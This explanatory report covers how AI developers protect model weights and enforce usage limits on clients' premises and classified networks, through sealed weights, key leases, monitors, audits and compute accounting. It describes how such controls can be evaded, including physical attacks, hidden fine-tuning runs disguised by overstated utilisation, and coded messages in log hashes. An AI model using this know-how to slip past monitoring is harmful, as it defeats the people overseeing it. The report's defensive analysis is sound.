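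The GPU needs protection as well as the CPU because the weights are there most of the time. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, can encrypt data passing to and from the CPU and sign their own attestations. An AI chip without these features can be attached to a protected environment on the CPU, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", since the data travels between the two chips unencrypted.

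### Who controls what in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties so that none has both the readable weights and the client's data. The table lists the five parties most relevant to copying.

| Party | What it controls | What the design keeps from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the developer) | The software image, the encryption of the weights, the conditions for releasing the key | The client's systems, stored data and operating logs |
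| Enterprise data owner (the client) | Who may use the model, what data goes in, where answers go, which logs to keep | Readable weights and their keys |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network, power | Readable weights, their keys and decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | The list of approved measurements, the key server | Administration of the client's machines |
| Supplier of the security software | Tools for measurement and attestation | The model's keys, unless it also runs the key server |

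On a client's premises, the enterprise data owner and the platform operator are often the same organisation. The party with the most to gain from copying the weights then controls the power supply, the network and access to the server room. NVIDIA trusts the operator only to keep the service available. The operator can switch the machine off or block its connection, which would stop the model but not reveal the weights.

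The design aims to stop an administrator from reading the image's memory, taking unencrypted weights from a disk or attaching ordinary debugging tools. It does not protect against flaws in the program that runs the model, a dishonest administrator of the key server, physical attacks, or side channels, which are information such as timing that leaks from a chip as it works.

The program that runs the model is a serious weak point, because the client chooses all its inputs. A carefully constructed input could exploit a bug to take control of the program, and attestation would still show that the approved program had started. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a small image with as little outside software as possible. They also want it to work with many models, so that developers rarely have to change it.

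The image contains no secrets, because the client can take it apart and read it. The parties can therefore review it, but the two designs differ on how much review is needed. NVIDIA thinks that in many cases the parties only need to agree on signed software, permitted network connections, and rules for logs and keys. It reserves source-code review for high-assurance systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code.

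Even then, the program that runs may not match the code that the parties reviewed. Whoever builds the program from the source code could add something to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer to check for this with a reproducible build, in which several parties build the program separately and compare the results. If the files are identical, no single party added anything during the build, though all of them could have used the same compromised tools.

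Reviewing the source seems worth the trouble for weights this valuable, since attestation cannot reveal mistakes in an approved program.

### Where to keep the key

A typical key is 32 bytes long, while the weights may fill a terabyte. The key is therefore far easier to smuggle out than the weights, and it decrypts every copy the developer encrypted with it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for too many copies. A developer could encrypt the weights with a different key for each client, so that a key leaked by one would not decrypt another's copy. Every copy would still contain the same weights, so a thief would need to succeed with only one client.

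The size of the weight file also complicates encryption. AES-GCM, a common method, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so a terabyte of weights has to be split into at least 15 pieces. Reusing a key too often can weaken it, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this is more likely with large models.

The easiest place to run the key server is the developer's account with a cloud company, since some cloud key services can already check attestations. But the cloud company, or anyone who took over the account, could change the release rules and decrypt the weights. A developer that runs the key server on its own machine avoids this risk, but has to build the server securely and protect its connection to the client.

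The key server could also run inside a protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the US research organisation RAND effectively requires this for models whose theft would be most dangerous. This arrangement keeps the key away from the developer's staff, who may also be tempted to steal. But if the environment is in the client's building, breaking into it could expose the key, and the developer has no server of its own to switch off.

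A key server under someone else's control cannot protect the weights if it relies only on software rules, because its operator could bypass them. This limit is relevant to NVIDIA's design, whose documented implementation uses products from the security company Fortanix. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* notes that Fortanix sells both hosted and on-premises products, and that other companies' key managers could do the same job. A key manager on the client's premises would need its own hardware protection.

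### Which limits sealed weights can enforce

If the hardware and the approved software work as intended, the developer can turn several contractual limits into conditions for using the key.

| Limit | Can sealed weights enforce it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Approved machine | Yes | The key server releases keys only to chips on its list |
| Approved software | Yes | Changed software produces a different measurement |
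| Period of use | Yes | The image stops when its permission expires |
| Number of running copies | Yes | Every start needs a key release, which the server can count |
| No fine-tuning | Yes, for these weights | The approved image contains no training program |
| Amount of inference | Partly | The image can count tokens and stop at a quota, but does not measure other work |
| Approved users | Partly | The image can require a login, but people can share logins |
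| Purpose | No | The image cannot establish why someone asked a question |
| Use of answers | No | Answers leave the protected environment as ordinary text |

Running copies are much easier to count when the weights are encrypted than when the client can read them. The hospital may have a hundred copies of the encrypted file, but if the key server has released one key to one machine, only that machine should be running the model. An auditor can check the developer's log of key releases without searching the hospital's disks.

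The ban on fine-tuning works because the hospital cannot add a training program without changing the image. A developer could instead permit limited fine-tuning by approving an image whose training program stops after an agreed number of steps. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave fine-tuning outside their design, so the developer and the hospital would have to work out the details. Neither approach prevents distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

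A quota inside the image likewise covers only one model. Some researchers have proposed chips that need a licence to keep computing, which would limit everything the chip runs.

Attestation identifies a chip, but by itself gives no evidence of the chip's location. A hospital could move an approved server to another country and still get a key, unless the developer could also check where the server was.

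### How long a key should last

Once the image has the key, the key server cannot take it back. If the developer only refuses to release the key again, a running machine could keep answering questions until someone restarts it. The approved software therefore has to include a time limit. The key comes with a lease, and the image erases both the key and the weights when the lease runs out.

Suppose leases last 24 hours and the image renews each one after 12. The model will keep running through any network failure of up to 12 hours. But if the developer discovers a breach and stops granting renewals, the model will run for another 12 to 24 hours. A one-hour lease cuts that to 30 to 60 minutes, but a network failure of an hour always stops the model. With a 30-day lease, the hospital could safely lose its connection for 15 days, but the developer might have to wait a month for the model to stop.

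An urgent order to stop does not solve the problem, because the client controls the network and can block the order. The image cannot distinguish a broken cable from one unplugged on purpose. If it keeps running during outages so that honest clients don't lose service, a dishonest client can disconnect it and keep using it for just as long.

The image also needs a clock that the client cannot change. If it relied on the server's ordinary clock, an administrator could extend the lease by setting the clock back. A counter inside the protected processor is safer, though the developer then has to trust the counter too.

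Short leases also help when someone finds a security flaw in an approved image. The developer can remove the flawed version from its list, and machines that have not updated will stop at their next renewal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that leaving a flawed version on the list can be devastating, because an attacker could start it and get the key.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when an approved image needs a key, so that attackers have fewer chances to reach it. Hourly lease renewals from many clients would undermine this by keeping the server online almost all the time. A developer may prefer longer leases if it worries more about attacks on its key server than about one client misusing the model for a few extra days.

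No lease can undo a successful theft, because readable weights run on machines that never contact the developer.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for stating the conditions under which a client's machine may decrypt a developer's weights. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that "WCM protects the model from the customer," whereas much of the earlier interest in protected hardware concerned the client's data.

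The exchange follows the steps above, with a key broker acting as the key server. The developer can later withdraw access if the conditions change. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE tested the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. The company also built its software package twice, independently, and got identical output across 5,948 files. This is a useful test of reproducibility, but it does not show that the code is secure.

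The public test suite contains 91 checks in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They test whether a program follows the rules of the exchange, for instance by refusing a key when the evidence doesn't match. They use made-up certificates and skip cryptographic verification of GPU attestations, so a product could pass all 91 with a serious mistake in how it verifies a GPU.

The public demonstration has a similar limitation. It runs both the key broker and the software requesting the key as one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. It shows how the exchange should work, but no chip protects anything. The hardware needs a separate test on the machine the developer plans to use.

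A contract that required only "conformance with the Weight Custody Manifest" would therefore provide much less security than it might appear. The developer should also require a test on the client's actual servers, and name the chips, firmware and software versions it will accept. The standard is still a developer preview, so the contract should specify which version of it applies.

### The cost in speed

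Protected hardware has to encrypt and decrypt data as it moves, which slows the model down. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues (2025) found that the protections on the H100 GPU reduced how much text a model could process in a given time by 4 to 8 per cent, with smaller losses when requests were longer or the chip processed more of them together. On Intel processors without a GPU, the loss was under 10 per cent, and answers took up to 20 per cent longer.

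At the upper end of the H100 range, 100 protected chips would do the work of 92 unprotected ones, so a client would need about 109 protected chips to match 100 unprotected ones. Buying 9% more chips is expensive for a large data centre but probably acceptable to a bank or hospital that could not otherwise use the model.

The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would not fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory that eight H100s have in total. Its weights would have to be spread over more chips, and the connections between the chips would also need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover the security of those connections in their paper.

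NVIDIA has gradually extended its protections to larger systems. In the *Release Notes* for the first general release of one version of its software, NVIDIA lists configurations with a single H100 or H200, and a separate mode for several H100s. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "near-native performance" across a whole rack of its newer Vera Rubin chips, but the measurements on the H100 can't confirm this.

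### When the client can open the machine

Researchers have published physical attacks that undermine attestation on current hardware. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against physical attack. Intel and AMD, whose processors run the protected software in many such systems, also exclude physical attacks of this kind from what their products are meant to stop.

That position is easier to defend in a cloud data centre, where the customer wants protection from other customers and from remote administrators. The cloud company also guards the building, and would lose a great deal of business if its staff were caught opening servers to steal data. On a client's premises, the client employs the guards and can take as long as it likes, so the chip makers' exclusion covers the attack that a dishonest client is best placed to attempt.

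Pattern Labs and Anthropic list protection against physical attacks among RAND's requirements for protected hardware at its two highest security levels. These levels are meant to resist thieves ranging from leading hacking groups to the most capable states. NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against physical attacks, so a developer following RAND's advice would need other defences before sending its most dangerous models to a client's site.

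Sealing the weights can still be useful because it makes copying difficult for an employee with administrator access, a hacker who breaks into the client's network, or a client unwilling to risk its contract and reputation by tampering with chips. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to ensure that attacks are not "economically or logically viable" while the software is running, but does not promise to make them impossible. An expensive attack might still be worthwhile for weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

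The risk also grows with the number of sites. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 50 clients has a 1 per cent chance of extracting the weights in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Real clients differ greatly, and because all 50 hold the same weights, the developer's security depends heavily on the least trustworthy of them.

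Some defences protect the room or cabinet instead of the chip. A developer can require tamper-evident seals, cameras, and sensors that alert it when someone opens a cabinet. Banks already store cryptographic keys in small devices designed to erase them if someone breaks in. Protecting a whole AI server this way is harder because it needs a lot of cooling and technicians have to open it for repairs. Seals reveal a break-in only when someone inspects them, and by then the client may have copied the weights.

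A guarded site can prevent the break-in. The developer could require the machines to be kept in a building run by another company, with guards who do not answer to the client and who let technicians work only in pairs. The client would lose some of the independence it wanted from having its own machines, but its data could still stay within its country and away from the developer.

A developer can also limit the damage from theft by offering a smaller or older model for use on clients' premises and keeping its most capable one on its own servers. The most capable model's weights then can't be stolen from a client's site, although some clients will want that model most.

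### Hardware that AWS runs in the client's building

The sealed-weights design assumes that the client operates the machines. In AWS AI Factories, the service behind the on-premises offer of Claude, the vendor operates them. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way. Clients use both Claude and OpenAI's models through Amazon Bedrock, with much the same software as in AWS's cloud.

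Only AWS personnel may operate the equipment, according to the service's FAQ. AWS can agree to use local staff with a particular nationality or security clearance. The client decides which accounts may use the system but does not administer the underlying machines. Someone trying to copy the weights would therefore have access much closer to a cloud customer's than to a server owner's.

Most of the public promises concern the client's data. AWS says that its staff cannot log in to the underlying machines or read their memory, and that inference can stay within the system on the client's site. Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků* reports that this block on staff access, called Zero Operator Access, covers both AWS's own Trainium chips and NVIDIA's GPUs. Business Quarter similarly presents the OpenAI offer as a solution for organisations that cannot send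 sensitive information outside.

Less is public about how AWS protects the weights from the client. Amazon has promised to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but the promise does not specify them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found no statement about who owns the weights on site and no suggestion that the client could take them away. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Nitro v7, AWS's latest security hardware, was one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. That suggests Anthropic considers the hardware good enough to protect its weights, but it could also have been thinking of clients' data.

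Barriers that stop anyone from reading a machine's memory may well protect the model weights in it as well as the client's data. However, AWS's promise that its operators have no access does not cover a client who opens the cabinet. The announcements also do not establish whether AWS releases a key for the weights only after attestation, as in NVIDIA's design.

Independent checks of these claims are also limited. Cornelißen found no outside audit of Zero Operator Access. In 2023 the security company NCC Group reviewed AWS's claims about an earlier version of Nitro, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite that review as third-party verification of AWS's limits on operators. The review predates Nitro v7 and the sale of Claude for use on clients' premises, so it is useful evidence about AWS's general approach but not about this system.

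The arrangement requires Anthropic to trust AWS as well as the chips. That may take little extra trust, since AWS already runs Claude in its own data centres. AWS also has its own reason to protect the weights, because if a client stole them, other developers might refuse to let AWS install their models on clients' premises.

AWS is more likely than a distant developer to notice tampering, because its staff maintain the machines and the machines are connected to one of its cloud regions. A server that disappeared for an afternoon should attract attention. The connection also makes it easier to withdraw a model, which is a useful control for Anthropic. Cornelißen warns clients that a change in terms or an export ban could stop them from using Claude even in their own data centre.

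Clients who need to operate without any outside connection may need another option, because Cornelißen found no description of an offline mode from either AWS or Anthropic. AWS runs the equipment, but in a building that the client owns or leases, so the equipment's physical security depends partly on the client's guards and locks.

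## What changes when the client is a government or an isolated network?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies do their most sensitive work on networks with no connection to the internet. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* names two that the US Department of Defense operates: SIPRNet for classified information and JWICS for top-secret material. A model can run on such a network, on government machines or in a data centre that a cloud company has set aside for classified work. But most of the evidence a developer would get from an ordinary client then stays inside the network.

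Logs of classified work are usually classified too, so the client cannot simply forward them. The client must approve an update to a safety filter before it comes in on a disk or through a controlled gateway. Auditors need security clearances, which only the government can grant or withdraw. Anthropic's clearance to support top-secret projects took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A right to audit on ten days' notice is therefore little use unless the auditor already has clearance.

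A government also has more influence than a company over what counts as a breach. If the contract permits "all lawful uses", the government's own lawyers are the first to decide which uses are lawful, and they may classify their reasoning. The developer can sue, but the US government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

### The limits Anthropic wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national-security work and supplies through partner companies. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight.

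In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

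Pentagon officials argued that private companies cannot dictate how the government uses technology in war. They denied that the dispute with Anthropic was about surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

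Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, accused Anthropic of claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. If so, his concern is understandable, because a commander may not be able to wait mid-operation for a company's answer. But Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, found no evidence that it had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

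Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work and normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries. The government made the designations formal in March, under two different laws.

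### What Anthropic could see, change or stop

Anthropic sued, and the evidence included an unusually detailed account of a developer's control over a model on classified systems, which the government did not rebut. Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was deployed. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have had to train a replacement, which the cloud company and the Pentagon would have tested before approving. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes a separate April filing in which the company told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch".

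Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. Evidence of misuse might therefore exist on the network without reaching Anthropic. Judge Lin's order describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means.

According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Anthropic had no technical way to tell whether this use stayed within its two limits.

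Anthropic had good reason to stress its lack of control, because the government was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. But that lack of control also means that Anthropic gave up a large customer rather than drop two promises from the government that it could not have checked. The promises may still have been useful, because many officials and contractors follow written rules even when nobody is watching, and a whistleblower can point to a clear prohibition. The Pentagon's determination to remove the terms suggests that it expected them to constrain its staff.

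Anthropic could also ask how Claude was being used, but asking turned out to be risky. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a Pentagon software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the episode as a reason to consider the company a risk. A developer without logs has few other ways to learn how a client is using its model.

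### The two court rulings

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also noted that the government's account of the danger had changed. On 17 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and government lawyers eventually said that access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

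A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply updates.

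The two rulings do not conflict on the technical facts. Anthropic cannot change a running model on a classified network, but it decides during training what the next model will refuse to do. Refusals learned in training work without a connection to the developer, so they are one of the few controls the developer has on an isolated network. The appeals court treated these refusals as part of the risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

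The Pentagon also needs to verify that a new model contains no hidden behaviour. It can test the model first, but only on prompts the testers think of. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin answered that this is equally true of other companies' models, as the government had conceded, so it was no reason to single out Anthropic.

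On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

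Meanwhile, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude. On 20 November, Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader description than the two restrictions in the court record. Anthropic cannot inspect the classified systems, so it would have to take the Pentagon's or a contractor's word that nobody had kept a copy of the model.

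### Could OpenAI verify its own limits?

Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified use. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that OpenAI will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", with conditions. It claims it can "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects these limits, because the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, and staff with security clearances stay involved.

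Running the models only in the cloud keeps the weights off drones and other equipment in the field. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. That is true of a weapon that has to work without a radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to another system that fires without human approval. Cloud deployment also doesn't guarantee that the developer can see how the model is used. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms, and Anthropic could not see the prompts.

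The classifiers could provide better evidence, for example by flagging a request to track a particular person. OpenAI does not explain who can read the flags. If the flags stay on the classified network, only people with security clearances can read them, and OpenAI needs the Pentagon's cooperation to install each update.

Even someone who read every prompt might not be able to tell whether the Pentagon had kept to the contract. Under wording added on 2 March, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". An analyst might ask the model to find patterns in location records without revealing whose they are, and a classifier cannot determine what the analyst intends.

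The clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing. But the only Pentagon policy with a version date in the published extracts is a January 2023 directive, cited for its rules on testing autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that the rest of the weapons clause would still bind the Pentagon if it changed its policy.

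Unlike a classifier, cleared staff can ask what a project is for. But the Pentagon decides which programmes they may enter, and they may not be allowed to tell their own managers what they find. Their job also includes helping the government use the models.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. The published extracts include no right to audit and don't name anyone to settle disagreements. OpenAI would also have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

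The table compares what is public about the two arrangements.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Partner companies' platforms | Cloud only |
| Monitoring | Records a risk score for each prompt | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Who sees the results | Not Anthropic | Not stated |
| Staff with clearance | Anthropic has clearance to support classified projects | Engineers help the government; safety researchers are "in the loop" |
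| Power over a deployed model | None | Control of the safety systems; no public detail on shutting down the model |

Critics and supporters of the deal disagree about how much OpenAI obtained. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called its safety measures "safety theater". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* describes the conditions as functionally identical to the ones Anthropic wanted. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes a claim that they were the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". The published wording is closer to a compromise, because it covers the same subjects as Anthropic's two limits but ties them to existing law and policy, whereas Anthropic wanted outright bans.

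OpenAI criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies, and Anthropic's evidence about Claude Gov supports that criticism. If OpenAI's cleared staff can read the classifiers' results, OpenAI should learn more than Anthropic could, but it has not shown that it can verify all three limits.

OpenAI shared Anthropic's opposition to the supply chain label and told the government so. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, and from retired senior military officers.

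### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists there and at two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos planned to operate Venado on a classified network.

For work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases", with advice from its own researchers who hold security clearances. An inspector could compare a list of approved projects with the logs. But OpenAI did not explain in the announcement who would do this, or whether it could withdraw approval after a project had started.

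Even less is public about custody of the weights. OpenAI did not say whether the laboratory would receive encrypted weights, who would hold any keys, or how OpenAI would confirm deletion when the arrangement ended. Los Alamos has armed guards and long experience of protecting secrets, which would make the weights hard for outsiders to steal but would not help OpenAI check what the laboratory itself does with them.

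### What can still work on an isolated network

Before losing access to the network, a developer can install a monitor alongside the model to block some requests and record others. Claude Gov's risk scores would be more useful to Anthropic if the contract gave access to them to a cleared reviewer from outside the unit using the model. If the weights are sealed, the developer could build the monitor into the approved software so that the model would not run without it. The monitor would still become outdated between approved updates.

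Cleared inspectors can read the records on site and take out only a short conclusion. As with servers, if they check 299 random sessions and find no breach, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all sessions contain one they would recognise. On a network with a million sessions, almost 10,000 could still contain such a breach. It therefore makes sense for inspectors to read the flagged sessions first and then a random sample of the rest. Neither check covers programmes they are not cleared to know about.

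The inspectors could work for the developer or for a government watchdog, such as a department's inspector general. A watchdog can probably get into more programmes than the developer's inspectors can, but it belongs to the same government as the client, so the developer would have to decide whether to trust it to report a breach that embarrassed its own department.

The client can also export limited records at fixed intervals, such as a quarterly report of the number of sessions, the tokens used and the flags in each category. Even these totals can be sensitive, since a sudden rise in use might reveal preparations for an operation. Rounding the figures and delaying the report for several months would reduce that risk, but the developer would learn of any problem later.

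The client could also export a hash of each day's log, so that an inspector who arrives months later can detect any changes. Ninety daily hashes fit on two or three printed pages. A security officer would have to recompute each hash before releasing it, because a hash looks like random characters and someone could substitute a coded message. The hashes would not show whether the log was complete when the system first recorded it.

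An expiring key is the strongest of these controls, because the model stops unless someone brings in a new authorisation. On an isolated network, a courier could deliver the authorisation every 90 days, after an inspector had confirmed that the monitor was running and the logs matched their hashes. This would give the developer some leverage over a client that refused inspection.

But a military client is unlikely to accept a model that a company can stop by not sending a courier with the renewal. The government's first argument against Anthropic was that it might cut off Claude during an operation, and Anthropic defended itself in court by showing that it had no power to do so. As a compromise, an official outside the military chain of command could issue the renewals, with an automatic extension during active operations. The developer would then rely on the government to enforce limits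 on itself, and the extension would keep the model running when the limit on autonomous weapons mattered most.

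## How can a limit on the amount of compute be checked?

When a developer hosts a model, it meters how much compute each client uses. If the client runs the model on its own or rented chips, an auditor has to estimate the total. Compute accounting, introduced earlier, compares what the chips could have done with the work the client declares.

### The formulas

For any set of chips:

available compute = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

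Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that it reaches in practice. The peak depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peaks for NVIDIA's A100 chip from 19.5 trillion operations a second for 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. If a limit does not name a format, the developer and the client could disagree by a factor of 32.

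A dense model uses all of its *N* weights for every token. To process *T* tokens, it needs roughly:

inference ≈ 2 × *N* × *T* FLOP

training ≈ 6 × *N* × *T* FLOP

The inference formula used earlier for token quotas covers a single forward pass through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the compute for the backward pass at about twice that of the forward pass, for a total of 6*N* per token. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It skips about half of the backward pass, so it needs only about 4*N* per token.

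The formulas count the operations the method requires, but chips may perform more. For example, a training program may discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. The draft contract discussed earlier avoids this problem by counting operations as if the chips ran at their peak rate.

Suppose a client has 64 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they average 40 per cent utilisation. In a day they supply:

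64 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes:

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The cluster could finish this in about 4.6 hours.

Sometimes the number of chips is enough to show that a client could not exceed the limit. The draft contract allowed 2 × 10²³ FLOP a month for training and fine-tuning. 64 chips running at their peak rate could perform only 1.7 × 10²³ operations in 30 days, so the client would need at least 78 such chips to exceed the limit. Outsiders could not do this calculation for the thresholds between OpenAI and Microsoft, because the companies never published a figure.

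A strict limit is much harder to check. If the contract forbids all fine-tuning, the auditor has to establish what the chips were doing all day, because 4.6 hours is enough for a breach.

### Matching capacity against declared work

Compute accounting is meant to check such a limit. The client keeps a register of every job, with its start time, chips, model and number of tokens. The auditor checks the entries and subtracts the verified work from the total compute available. The cluster has 1,536 chip-hours in a day and the fine-tuning run takes 292, so the auditor would have to account for more than 81 per cent of the day's chip-hours to rule out a hidden run.

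The main difficulty is knowing what utilisation to assume. Suppose the client declares that it spent the day answering requests with the same model and processed 3 billion tokens. At 2*N* FLOP per token, this also comes to 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 7.6 per cent of what the chips could do at their peak rate. An auditor who assumed 40 per cent utilisation would conclude that the work took only 4.6 hours, and might accuse an honest client of hiding what the chips did for the other 19.

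The client can reply, often correctly, that inference runs at much lower utilisation than training. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so the chip performs one operation per byte it reads. NVIDIA's H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so if it answers one request at a time, it uses only about a third of one per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it answers 30 requests together, it can use each weight 30 times for each read and reach about 10 per cent. This estimate ignores prompt processing, which is more efficient.

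Suppose the client says its chips were busy all day at an average of 7.6 per cent utilisation, but they really averaged 10 per cent. They would have finished the declared work in 18.2 hours, leaving 5.8 hours, which is enough for the fine-tuning run. To hide the run, the client only has to claim that its chips answered about 23 requests at a time instead of 30.

An auditor can reduce the uncertainty by re-running some of the declared work on identical chips. For inference, the auditor could replay requests of the same length at the same intervals, probably with made-up text to protect the client's users. If the replay reached 10 per cent utilisation, the client would have to explain why its own chips were slower. The client might blame old software or a badly configured server, so the contract should specify the software version and require a speed test at the start.

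Re-running training also requires access to the client's code and data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose re-running the training in a data centre that both sides trust, but call that "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list two unsolved problems with the method. Someone could design code or data to pass a partial re-run, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the best utilisation a given job could reach on a given cluster.

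### Bills and built-in counters

If the client rents its chips, the cloud company's bill is a good place to start, because it comes from someone other than the client who has their own reasons to count chip-hours correctly. A bill for 64 chips over 30 days would show 46,080 chip-hours. Multiplying that by a chip's peak rate gives an upper limit on the work the chips did. The bill does not show whether they were training, answering requests or idle.

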